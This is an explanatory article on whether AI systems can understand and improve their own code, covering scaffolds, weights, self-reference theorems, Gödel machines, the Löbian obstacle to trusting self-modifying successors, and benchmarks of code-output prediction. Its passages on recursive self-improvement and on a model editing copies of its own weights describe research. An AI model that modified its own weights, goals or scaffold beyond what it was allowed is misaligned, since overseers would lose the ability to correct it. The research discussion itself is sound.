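# Whether AI systems can understand their own source code, and what AGI would need from them

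## What an AI system's own source code is

Source code is the text of a program as people write and read it. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that understood its own source code could find and correct faults in it. It might also build a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. It features in many accounts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and it underlies the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Most of the AI systems that raise the question today consist of a large language model and the software around it. A large language model is a program that has learned how to continue a text from very large amounts of text. People wrote only part of what determines how such a system behaves, so "its own source code" can mean several things.

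The idea of a machine that reworks its own program is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 20 February 1947 the mathematician Alan Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer that then existed only as a design. In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Turing (1947) asked his audience to imagine a machine whose programs, which he called "instruction tables", could sometimes modify themselves. After a while the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", but the machine might still produce the results its builders wanted, only more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who goes well beyond what the master taught, and thought one would have to call such a machine intelligent.

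Instructions were easy to alter on the machine Turing described, because they shared one memory with numbers. In one programming trick from his lecture, the machine computes a 1 or a 0 and adds it to an instruction, which changes what the instruction does. Deciding which alteration to make is a separate problem. Turing wanted a machine that learns from experience, and he said that self-alteration supplied a mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". Fan, He and colleagues (2026) used that sentence as the motto for their experiments on a self-editing model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, but left out the last clause.

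### What runs when an agent answers

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, for instance to open files, search the web or execute programs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent to students as a language model plus a harness. The harness, or scaffold, is an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair some software that crashes. The scaffold first assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model, from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model outputs more text. If this text contains a call to a tool, such as one to open the file where the crash occurs, the scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the running text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats, with no person steering it, until the agent finishes or reaches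 a limit. The scaffold also stores whatever the agent will need later, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next.

Each call runs the model code, the program that computes the model's output. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* implements this program and the code for training in 200 lines of Python. It trains a tiny model on 32,000 first names and then generates new ones, such as "karia". The model code first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model processes. In microgpt every letter is a token, while large models use a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, in which a common word is one token and a rare word is several. The code looks up a list of numbers for each token and transforms the list layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron processes the result at each position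 separately. After the last layer, the code computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

A forward pass is one such computation from input to output. The new token is added to the text, and the next forward pass begins. A model's context window is the longest text it can process at once, which is 16 tokens in microgpt.

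A forward pass involves two kinds of numbers. The weights, or parameters, are what the model learned in training, and they stay the same for every text. The activations, or hidden states, are temporary values that the code computes from the weights for each text. microgpt has 4,192 weights. The largest version of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, had 1.6 billion, and Karpathy puts today's large models at hundreds of billions.

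### What produced the weights

Nobody wrote the 4,192 weights. They start out random, and the training code changes them a little at a time through gradient training. At each step, it runs the model over one name from the data and measures how badly the model predicted each next letter. The loss for each letter is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next, and the code averages these losses over the name. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0. The code then computes the gradient, which is how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. microgpt has 27 tokens, the letters and one marker for the start and end of a name, so blind guessing gives a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, roughly the same as guessing among eleven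 equally likely letters.

Large models go through the same loop, but with trillions of tokens of text and for months on thousands of processors. Developers then train them further on selected conversations and on the models' own answers, scored by a person or a program. Karpathy lists many such differences between his program and a commercial one, and says none of them changes the core algorithm.

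He proposes a small experiment that shows where the behaviour comes from. If you replace the file of first names with a file of city names and train again, the program will generate city names, although no other line of its code has changed. The trained model has also learned that "u" tends to follow "q", which no line of the code mentions. That pattern is stored somewhere in the 4,192 numbers, and finding where requires examining the numbers as well as the code.

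A question about an AI system's "source code" may concern the scaffold, the model code, the training code or the weights. The weights are not strictly source code, since they are data that the model code reads from a file. But they do most of what a program does in other software, because they determine how the system answers each question. An AI system could therefore understand every line that people wrote for it and still not know why it gets a certain kind of problem wrong.

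### The sizes compared

The written part of an AI system is small enough to read. Karpathy's *nanoGPT*, which he describes as plain and readable, has about 300 lines that define the model and about 300 that train it. It can train a GPT-2 with 124 million weights from scratch or load the weights that OpenAI published, so the same code can run different models. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that one complete ChatGPT-style chatbot has around 8,000 lines, including the code to train it, run it and provide a web page for users.

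The table shows how much text these programs and their weights would make if printed for a language model to read, assuming ten tokens per line of code, four tokens per weight and a context window of one million tokens.

| Material | Size | Tokens | Context windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt, all code | 200 lines | 2,000 | 0.002 |
| microgpt, weights | 4,192 numbers | 17,000 | 0.017 |
| nanoGPT, model and training code | 600 lines | 6,000 | 0.006 |
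| GPT-2, smallest version, weights | 124 million numbers | 496 million | 496 |
| nanochat, all code | 8,000 lines | 80,000 | 0.08 |
| A mid-sized current model, weights | 27 billion numbers | 108 billion | 108,000 |

Even in microgpt, the weights take up about eight times as much text as the code. The weights of the 27-billion-weight model would fill 108,000 context windows, and reading them once at 1,000 tokens a second would take nearly three and a half years. The assumptions are rough, but an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion. The table does understate the amount of code in a commercial system. Serving millions of users takes software that groups requests, spreads one model over many processors and stores its numbers at reduced precision, in addition to the few hundred lines at the core.

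A model that can write and run programs can use one to go through the whole file of its own weights and return a summary, such as which rows of a matrix have unusually large values. This is a better way to study the weights than reading the numbers one by one.

### Its own code and code of the same kind

If a language model correctly explains every line of nanoGPT, it has explained the same kind of program as its own model code. But people have discussed nanoGPT at length in public, so the explanation may come entirely from what the model learned from those discussions. To show knowledge of its own code, the model would have to be right about something that differs between itself and related models, such as the layer in which one of its own errors arises.

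The weights a model edits can be more or less closely its own. Fan and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier experiment in which a frontier model edited a much smaller one. In their own main experiment, the editing model and the edited model start from identical weights. The edits go into a copy, which runs only when the editor requests it, and the editor's weights don't change during the session. In a further experiment, the researchers overwrote part of the copy with noise and had the intact model look for the damage. "Own weights" here therefore means the same numbers, not the process that is doing the thinking.

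A scaffold is even less tied to one agent. It can run several models, and the same model can run under many scaffolds, so a scaffold belongs to an agent only while it is running that agent's model.

For much of the work, it does not matter whether the code is the system's own. A bug in a scaffold is equally hard to find whichever agent the scaffold serves. The distinction does matter for recursive self-improvement, because an agent starts the next round as a better agent only if the scaffold it improved was its own. It also matters for introspection, in which a model reports an internal state and the state itself causes the report. If models can introspect, they have a source of information about themselves that they lack about any other model.

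### What a model can get at

A closed model is one whose weights stay on its developer's computers, while users send and receive text. In normal operation, it works only from its weights and the contents of its context window. Karpathy explains that in ChatGPT, the developer's instructions, the user's message and the reply so far are all tokens in a single sequence. The weights act on this sequence, but neither they nor the activations appear in it. If a user asks such a model how many layers it has, its answer will normally come from its training data or its prompt, or be a guess.

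A closed model can have more information about itself when it runs as part of an agent. If the scaffold's files are on the computer where the agent works, the model can open them. If it has network access, it can question another running copy of itself and study the replies, as an outside tester would. Its developer could also give it the training code and the weights. There is no technical obstacle to this, because "closed" describes only what the public can access.

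Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and give them to the model. Fan and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-27B, the model size in the last row of the table. They gave the model its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. It could also request its hidden states on texts of its choice and have the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems. Each session allowed 20 runs of the model and 200 executions of code, and the software blocked gradient training. The model worked on the weights by writing short programs and receiving their output, so the 27 billion numbers never passed through its context window. However, even an open-weight release may leave out the training code or data that produced the weights.

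### Five tests of understanding

Karpathy leaves it to his readers to decide whether a language model "understands" anything, remarking that the mechanism is a large mathematical function and involves no magic. A definition based on performance is more useful for comparing what systems can do with code. The following five tests apply to scaffolds, training code and weights, and are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. The examples come from microgpt.

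1. Predict behaviour: state what a program will do with a given input before anyone runs it. A reader who understands microgpt will predict a loss near 3.3 at the first step, because an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over 27 tokens.
2. Explain behaviour: name the parts that bring it about, in a form that an experiment could refute. For example, attention is the only step that carries information from earlier letters to later ones. If that is right, a version without attention can take account of the current letter and its position in the name, and of nothing before it.
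3. Locate a fault: work back from a failure to the lines or the weights responsible. One line of microgpt sets the gradients back to zero after each update. Without it the program still runs and reports no error, but old gradients pile up in the new ones and distort the training.
4. Make a change with a foreseen effect: say beforehand what will change and what will not, and then check both. Lowering the "temperature", a number that divides the scores before the draw, should make the generated names more conventional and leave the weights as they are.
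5. Make an improvement that holds on new cases: raise performance on held-out problems, meaning problems that played no part in making the change. In microgpt this would be a lower loss on names outside the training file.

Fan and colleagues write the improvement test for weights as an inequality. Let θ stand for the weights, Δ for an edit and Acc for the expected share of correct answers on held-out problems. The edit is an improvement if Acc(θ ⊕ Δ) > Acc(θ), where θ ⊕ Δ means the weights after the edit. Both accuracies must be estimated from a sample, and a model's score varies from run to run because it draws its tokens at random. The researchers therefore give both versions the same problems and random seeds, then average the differences problem by problem. Suppose that, of 100 problems with one answer each, an edit turns six from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The gain is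 4 percentage points, but its standard error is about 2.8 points, so chance could easily account for it and a reliable test would need more data.

A system can pass the improvement test while understanding very little. Gradient training regularly does, though it computes only which way to adjust each parameter. An agent that tries a hundred random edits and keeps the best one may also succeed. A gain on new cases is therefore much better evidence of understanding when the system also explained beforehand what the change would do and why. Prediction, at the other end of the order of difficulty, is also an exception, because it is easy for many everyday programs but computability theory rules out any method that would predict the behaviour of every program.

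## What logic allows a program to know about itself

Prediction has a limit in logic, but possession of one's own text does not. A program can contain its complete source code and compute with it. The standard demonstration is a quine, a program that takes no input and outputs exactly its own text. This one is in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `s`. The template consists of `s = `, a gap marked `%r`, a line break written as `\n`, and the second line with its percent sign doubled. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result. The marker `%r` inserts text as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with the line break as `\n`, so the output begins with an exact copy of the first line. The doubled percent sign `%%` prints as a single one, so the rest of the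 output is an exact copy of the second line.

The program can do more with its text than print it. Replacing the second line with `print(len(s % s))` and changing the template to match makes the program output 50, the number of characters in its own code.

In 1938 the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that any computation could take the place of the counting. Let φₑ be the function that the program with text e computes, and let Q be any computable function of two things, a program text and an input. Kleene's second recursion theorem states that some program e satisfies

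φₑ(y) = Q(e, y) for every input y.

For any computation Q that takes a program's text and an input, some program computes Q on its own text and that input. The proof uses the same construction as the quine. Let S(p, x) be the text of program p with its first input fixed as x. Let p be the program that takes x and y and computes Q(S(x, x), y), and let e be S(p, p). Running e on y means running p on p and y, which gives Q(S(p, p), y) = Q(e, y). The expression `s % s` in the Python program does the job of S(x, x).

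An agent whose scaffold is stored on its computer does not need this construction, since it can read the file. The theorem shows that a program can refer to itself in this way without contradiction, and it makes the proofs about the limits of prediction very short.

### The argument from size

The quine reproduces its own 40 characters from a template of 20. As far as text is concerned, this is a small counterexample to the popular argument that no mind can fully understand itself because a complete model of the mind would be as large as the mind and leave no room for anything else.

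A description can be shorter than the thing it describes if the thing has some regularity. But there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless compression scheme can shorten them all. A memory of n bits therefore cannot always hold both an exact record of its own contents and something else. The argument from size is right about that, but people seldom use "understanding" to mean an exact record of every bit. For example, a reader of microgpt can predict its first loss without knowing any of its weights.

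A large model's weights may have too little regularity to compress much, but a program that goes through them part by part needs little memory. To find the largest weight, for example, it only has to hold the weight it is reading and the largest so far. It can also save notes to disk and reread them later, so its working memory does not limit how much it can examine.

Inspecting a system piece by piece is slow, particularly where the parts interact. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and some faults arise only when three or more parts act together. So the argument fails as a proof of impossibility, but the difficulty is real. Its severity depends on how far the system breaks down into parts that someone can understand separately.

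### What no general method can decide

A program that tried to predict its own output by completely simulating itself would never finish, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation of itself, and so on without end. A cleverer method might avoid this regress for many programs, but computability theory shows that no method avoids it for all of them.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose someone had a procedure `halts` that always gave the right answer. Kleene's theorem would then allow the following program, in which `own_text` stands for the program's own source code:

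```
if halts(own_text):
    while True: pass
```

The program loops forever if `halts` returns "yes" and stops at once if it returns "no". The answer is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

Rice's theorem extends this from halting to everything a program computes. If some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is "returns the correct sum for every pair of numbers". The proof is nearly the same. Given one program that has the property and one that lacks it, we can write a third that applies the supposed procedure to its own text. If the answer is "yes", the third program behaves like the one that lacks the property, and if the answer is "no", it behaves like the one that has it, so the procedure is wrong about the third program.

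Both theorems concern a single method that must be right about every program, and they leave a good deal open:

- Many individual programs are easy to settle. microgpt has a fixed number of training steps and a maximum length for each name, so a reader can see that it halts.
- A checker may answer "unknown". The type checkers that programmers use every day work in this spirit, and reject some correct programs as the price of never passing certain errors.
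- Questions with a time limit are decidable. To learn whether a program stops within a million steps, run it for a million steps.
- Testing settles the cases tested. It can refute a claim about all inputs, though it cannot prove one unless the inputs are few enough to try them all.

Strictly speaking, the theorems do not apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A closed program with n bits of memory must stop or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, so running it for that long would show whether it halts. With only 300 bits, that limit is about 10⁹⁰ steps, so finite memory is little help in practice.

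None of this depends on whether the program under study is the system's own. Self-knowledge does add a complication, because a program that receives a forecast of its own output can do the opposite. An AI system could be built to contradict every prediction it is shown, but outsiders could still predict its output accurately if they didn't show it the forecast.

### The Gödel machine

If some facts about a program are provable, a system could make only changes that it has proved to be good. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design. The design is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical sentences about their own provability.

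The initial program has two main parts. One is a problem solver, which interacts with the environment and may be quite poor at it. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of any part of the program, including the searcher itself. The searcher starts from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state;
- the initial program, whose text the machine can contain for the same reason that a quine can;
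- the rewards and the costs of computation;
- what the designer knows about the environment, along with the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability;
- the utility function u, typically the expected sum of rewards over the rest of the machine's life.

The searcher generates candidate rewrites and proofs about them. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observed part of the machine's state, so an invalid step cannot get in. A rewrite runs only after the searcher has proved a "target theorem" of this form:

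u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here s(t₁) is the state of the machine at a time t₁ in the near future, and Env(t₁) is the state of the environment at that time. The symbol ⊕ means that one bit of the machine's state is set to the value shown. The machine switches to the rewrite if the bit is 1 and continues running the old program if it is 0. The theorem is therefore that switching has higher expected utility than not switching.

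The right-hand side covers everything the old program might still do, including finding a better rewrite later. A proof of the target theorem therefore also shows that it is not worth waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine adopts is globally optimal, given its utility function and the consistency of its axioms. This guarantee is limited because the axioms about the environment may be false, and the result does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

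In some cases the proof would be short. Suppose the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever, but the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that produces no reward. The machine can prove, without calculating the exact utility of either option, that it should stop the set-up and press the lever.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. He answers the objection from Rice's theorem by arguing that the theorem covers infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. He adds that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This second reply is less convincing, since people routinely adopt unproved improvements because they did well in trials, and language models are trained in the same way.

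### Why no practical one exists

The proof searcher is guaranteed to be efficient only up to constant factors, which can be enormous. It gives each proof-generating program w a share of the running time equal to a preset probability P(w), so finding a proof takes about 1/P(w) times as long as running the right w would. If there are ten equally likely instructions, a program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 30,000 years to run the first step of such a program. Designers can shorten the search by adding useful theorems as axioms, and Schmidhuber ends by calling the choice of theorems the open practical question.

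Bas Steunebrink, then a researcher at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, was trying to build a Gödel machine. *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Sleight, the platform he had made for it. Programs on Sleight can read and change their own code and their list of unfinished tasks while they run, and they have about 50 million opportunities a second to interrupt themselves. He considered this part of the problem solved, but he was still encoding Sleight's rules for executing programs in a form that a program running on it could reason about.

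The reasoning was the hard part, because automated theorem provers normally assume that what they reason about does not change, while a Gödel machine's prover has to prove facts about running code that includes the prover. Even reading memory can be a problem. The instruction pointer, which records where the computer is in a program, changes while the program reads it. Schmidhuber's design therefore first checks whether a stretch of memory would change during the reading, and reads it only if it would not.

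Steunebrink distinguishes such "in-vivo" inspection from "ex-vivo" inspection of a frozen copy, which is easier but shows only a past state. He applies the same distinction to self-modification. An agent that modifies itself in place may disable itself permanently, whereas one that modifies a copy produces a successor. Fan and colleagues' experiment was ex vivo in this sense, because the model edited a copy of its weights.

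A self-rewriting prover also needs a way to check proofs about its own proof system. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned outside reviews of research on this problem in HOL, a formal system for machine-checked proofs. One reviewer observed that the researchers had described a proof system inside HOL but had apparently not built a working checker for it there, which self-updating programs seem to need.

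The design is also hard to apply to language models because, to prove that a new set of weights is better, the machine would need axioms describing what it will be asked and what counts as a good answer. Nobody has such axioms for open-ended conversation. Later self-improving agents mostly test whether a change is better instead of proving it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Faster search and better axioms would still leave a problem in the logic itself. Let T be a consistent formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem says that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ, which would amount to proving that everything T proves is true, because it would then prove every sentence and be inconsistent.

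The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself, as a quine does, and is equivalent in T to □ψ → φ. If T proves ψ, then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because the proof of ψ can be checked within T, and so it proves φ. This argument can itself be formalized in T, so T proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, therefore □ψ, and therefore φ. When φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's conclusion that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

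Suppose an agent acts only when T proves that the action serves its goal, and is considering whether to build a more capable successor with the same goal and rule. The agent knows that the successor will do an action b only if T proves "b serves the goal". To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude from this that b does serve the goal. This requires the step from □φ to φ, which T does not allow in general. If the agent could list the successor's actions beforehand, it could check each one directly, but a more capable successor is useful because it will find actions the agent has not thought of.

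*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle. A simple workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory, T plus an axiom that T's theorems are true. The agent can then approve a successor that reasons in T, but that successor can approve only a successor with a weaker theory, so each generation is logically weaker than the last. The paper offers technical methods that avoid this decline in certain settings, but leaves open what rule an agent should follow when it reasons with probabilities.

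The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber gives an example of a proof he considers easy, which shows that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small overhead. But a faster searcher is valuable only if the rewrites it finds are good, and to show that, the machine would have to rely on its future theorems being true. Yudkowsky's post on the draft paper calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching "underspecified".

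Limited computing power does not by itself remove the problem. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

A system that accepts changes because they pass tests never has to infer φ from □φ, so the obstacle does not rule out self-improvement in general. Yudkowsky prefers proof for changes that could cause a catastrophe, for instance by corrupting the code that represents the system's goals. Each change accepted through testing carries some risk of error, and the risks add up. If the risk is 1% per change and independent, the chance of getting through 100 changes without an error is about 37%. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk at each step. He concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but argues that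 someone who cannot solve the idealised problem is not ready for the real one. A reader objected in a comment on the post that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of a future AI, and that work on any one of them would probably prove irrelevant. The success of language models, which do not choose their actions by proof, has strengthened that objection.

### Replies that use probability

The problem of self-trust may be easier for a system that assigns probabilities to sentences than for one that must prove them. The first proposal of this kind starts from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently rich consistent language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it were not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents a "loophole"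 that Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found in this theorem.

Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to φ. The principle is that if a < P(φ) < b, then the system assigns probability 1 to the statement "a < P(φ) < b". The system thus knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. This imprecision avoids the liar paradox. If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < 0.5", a consistent assignment gives G a probability of exactly 0.5. The system can narrow this down to between 0.499 and 0.501, or further, without ever determining whether it is below 0.5. The result proves that suitable probabilities exist but does not provide a way to compute them.

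*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a computable procedure, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. It revises them each day as it computes for longer and a separate process proves more theorems. According to the self-trust theorem, roughly, if today's probability for a sentence φ is conditioned on the inductor assigning φ a probability above 95% on a given later day, the result is at least 95%. This holds even if the inductor currently assigns φ a low probability.

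*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) distinguishes this kind of trust from the weaker condition of expecting no change on average. Suppose a reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to move to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Its expected future probability is 0.5, the same as its current one, so it meets the weaker condition. But if it would still give φ a probability of 0.5 after learning which way it will move, it does not trust its later opinion.

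The inductor's trust in its later beliefs also has an exception, as it should. Let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), the inductor will give φ a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so today's probability for φ, conditional on that, should be 0. The theorem allows this because under it today's beliefs have only limited-precision access to the later ones, so the trust need not hold at the 0.5 borderline, where the paradox arises.

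These guarantees hold in the limit, as n grows, and put no bound on how long a particular belief takes to become reliable. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on problems of any substantial size. A logical inductor produces only beliefs, so a system that used one to approve its successors would still need a rule for turning those beliefs into decisions.

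## Predicting what code will do without running it

No method can predict the behaviour of every program, but most programs people write are not designed to defeat prediction. Researchers test how well a language model predicts such programs by switching off its tools, giving it a program and an input, and asking for the output.

The model can answer at once or reason in writing first. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another. If the model writes down an intermediate value, later forward passes can read it from the text. The model can therefore trace a long execution one line at a time, as long as its notes fit in the context window.

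### Simulating a loop

Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, used a contest program whose core, slightly condensed, looks like this:

```
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        cnt0, cnt1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        cnt0, cnt1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += cnt1
print(ans)
```

The program goes through a string S of zeros and ones and updates three variables at each character. For S = 00110, a model that simulates it has to write out something like this:

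| Character | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The output is 9. At the second 1, `cnt0` takes the old value of `cnt1`, which is 2, and `cnt1` becomes the old value of `cnt0` plus 1, which is also 2. A model that mistakenly used the new `cnt0` would get 3 for `cnt1` and output 11.

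Let p be the chance of getting one step right. If the steps are independent and the model never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. With p = 0.999, this is 99.5% for five steps but about 37% for 1,000. For a 90% chance of getting 1,000 steps right, the model could average no more than about one mistake per 9,500 steps.

Prediction does not always require simulating every step, though. Chen and colleagues also used a string of 1,002 characters, "01" repeated 501 times. After k repetitions `ans` is k(k + 1), so the output is 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that notices the pattern in the first few rows can replace 1,002 updates with one multiplication, but it may guess the wrong pattern. A model that finds such shortcuts can do better than pⁿ, which describes pure simulation.

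### Outputs and intermediate values

The best-known test of this kind is *CRUXEval* (2024). A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote its 800 short Python functions around standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. In output prediction, the model under test gets a function and an input and must state the result. In input prediction, it gets the function and the result and must find any input that produces that result. If a function turns text into capitals and the result is "ABC", then "abc" and "Abc" are both correct. *CRUXEval* leaves out functions with complex arithmetic or many steps, as *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) explains, which limits how far mistakes can compound.

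The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) gave scores of about 56% on both tasks and called the results highly promising. *CWM* (2025) reported that a model from Meta reached 94.3% on output prediction. With scores this high, the test does little to distinguish between strong models.

Chen and colleagues made a harder test from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them contest solutions. Each of its 400 cases has a short and a long input for the same program, and the model predicts the output for both. For the long input, it also predicts the values of several variables at a point inside a loop and again just after the loop ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the four model families.

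| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside loop | Variables after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
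| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of a model's ability to predict what code will do depends on written reasoning. Without it, even the strongest model correctly predicts fewer than half of the short runs and very few of the intermediate values.

There is only weak evidence that compounding error causes the drop from short to long runs. A longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers or a longer answer. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for task type and model, doubling the number of steps raised the odds of a mistake by only about 5%, and the confidence interval included no effect. The effect should be much stronger if models were simulating every step, so they may be taking shortcuts on many of the programs. The low scores for variables after the loop fit this explanation, since a formula for `ans` gives the final output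 without the other variables. But those questions would be harder anyway because they require several values to be right at once.

Contest programs are also easier to predict than some real software. Chen and colleagues included one routine from NetworkX, a widely used library for analysing networks, and ran it on 30 graphs. The best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six settings produced no correct answers. This shows how far scores can fall, although one routine cannot represent library code in general.

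Models were better than expected at predicting whether a program stops. The CWM paper tested this on 230 C programs translated into Python, half of which terminate. With written reasoning, both CWM and Qwen3-32B judged about 94% of them correctly, whereas always answering "it stops" would score 50%. The paper had assumed the task would be hard because the problem is undecidable. But undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, and these 230 all came from collections in which someone had already settled the answer.

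### Whether two programs do the same thing

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Simulating both on one input can show that they differ, but to show that they are equivalent, a model has to reason about how they behave on all inputs.

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can tell if two programs are equivalent, using 2,400 pairs, half of them equivalent. Some equivalent pairs were made to look very different with tools such as a superoptimizer, which searches for faster machine code and proves that it does the same as the original. In one pair, a loop counts the 1s in a binary number bit by bit, and its replacement uses a processor instruction made for the purpose. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini, judged 78.0% of all pairs correctly. When the programs differed only in their variable names, the best score was 91.2%.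 In the two hardest categories, the best scores were 62.3% and 68.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Models tended to judge programs different when their structure had changed a lot, which suggests that they relied partly on resemblance.

The better models now rarely misjudge whether small edits change what a program does. For *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five automatic edits to short Python programs, such as renaming a variable or exchanging + and −. At most one of the edits to each program changed what it did. Qwen3-235B correctly judged whether the two versions were equivalent for 99.69% of 4,500 pairs.

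The next task was to identify which edit had changed the behaviour. Mistral-Small-24B, which scored 94.71% on equivalence, found the responsible edit in only 54.44% of cases. It could evidently tell that something was wrong but not which edit had caused it, and a programmer needs to know the cause to repair a fault. GPT-OSS-120B identified 97.07%, so not all language models share this weakness. All five models did badly when they had to reconstruct every edit in a valid order. The best got 39.27% right overall, and none exceeded 1.11% when there were five edits. But most of those edits had no effect on behaviour, so this task measures how carefully a model tracks edits as much as how well it understands what the programs do.

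Judging whether two programs do the same thing is harder when different people wrote them than when one is an automatic edit of the other. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) paired correct solutions to contest problems in C++, Java and Python with other correct solutions or with faulty ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored 97% on an older set of automatic edits, scored between 80% and 93% on the new pairs when both programs were in the same language. Its answers to the same question often varied from run to run.

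Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model isn't comparing the programs at all. Mistral-7B answered "yes" almost every time, so it classified every pair of correct solutions as equivalent but got only 2% to 3% of the other pairs right. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, it would score about as well as guessing. Some of the programs labeled "equivalent" may also differ on an input that nobody tried, because Sun and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it passed all the contest's tests.

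### New names and new rules

Many test programs are public, so a model may recall an answer from its training data instead of working it out. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested for this by renaming variables and functions, which does not change what a program does. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code. After the renaming, it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game.

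Renaming also lowered most scores for output prediction. On 96 contest solutions, GPT-4o fell from 82.9% to 68.7% when long strings of look-alike characters replaced the names. The researchers then gave the programs new inputs. On nine of these samples, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the output for the old input. With misleading names, the number fell to three, so familiar names seem to trigger some memorised answers.

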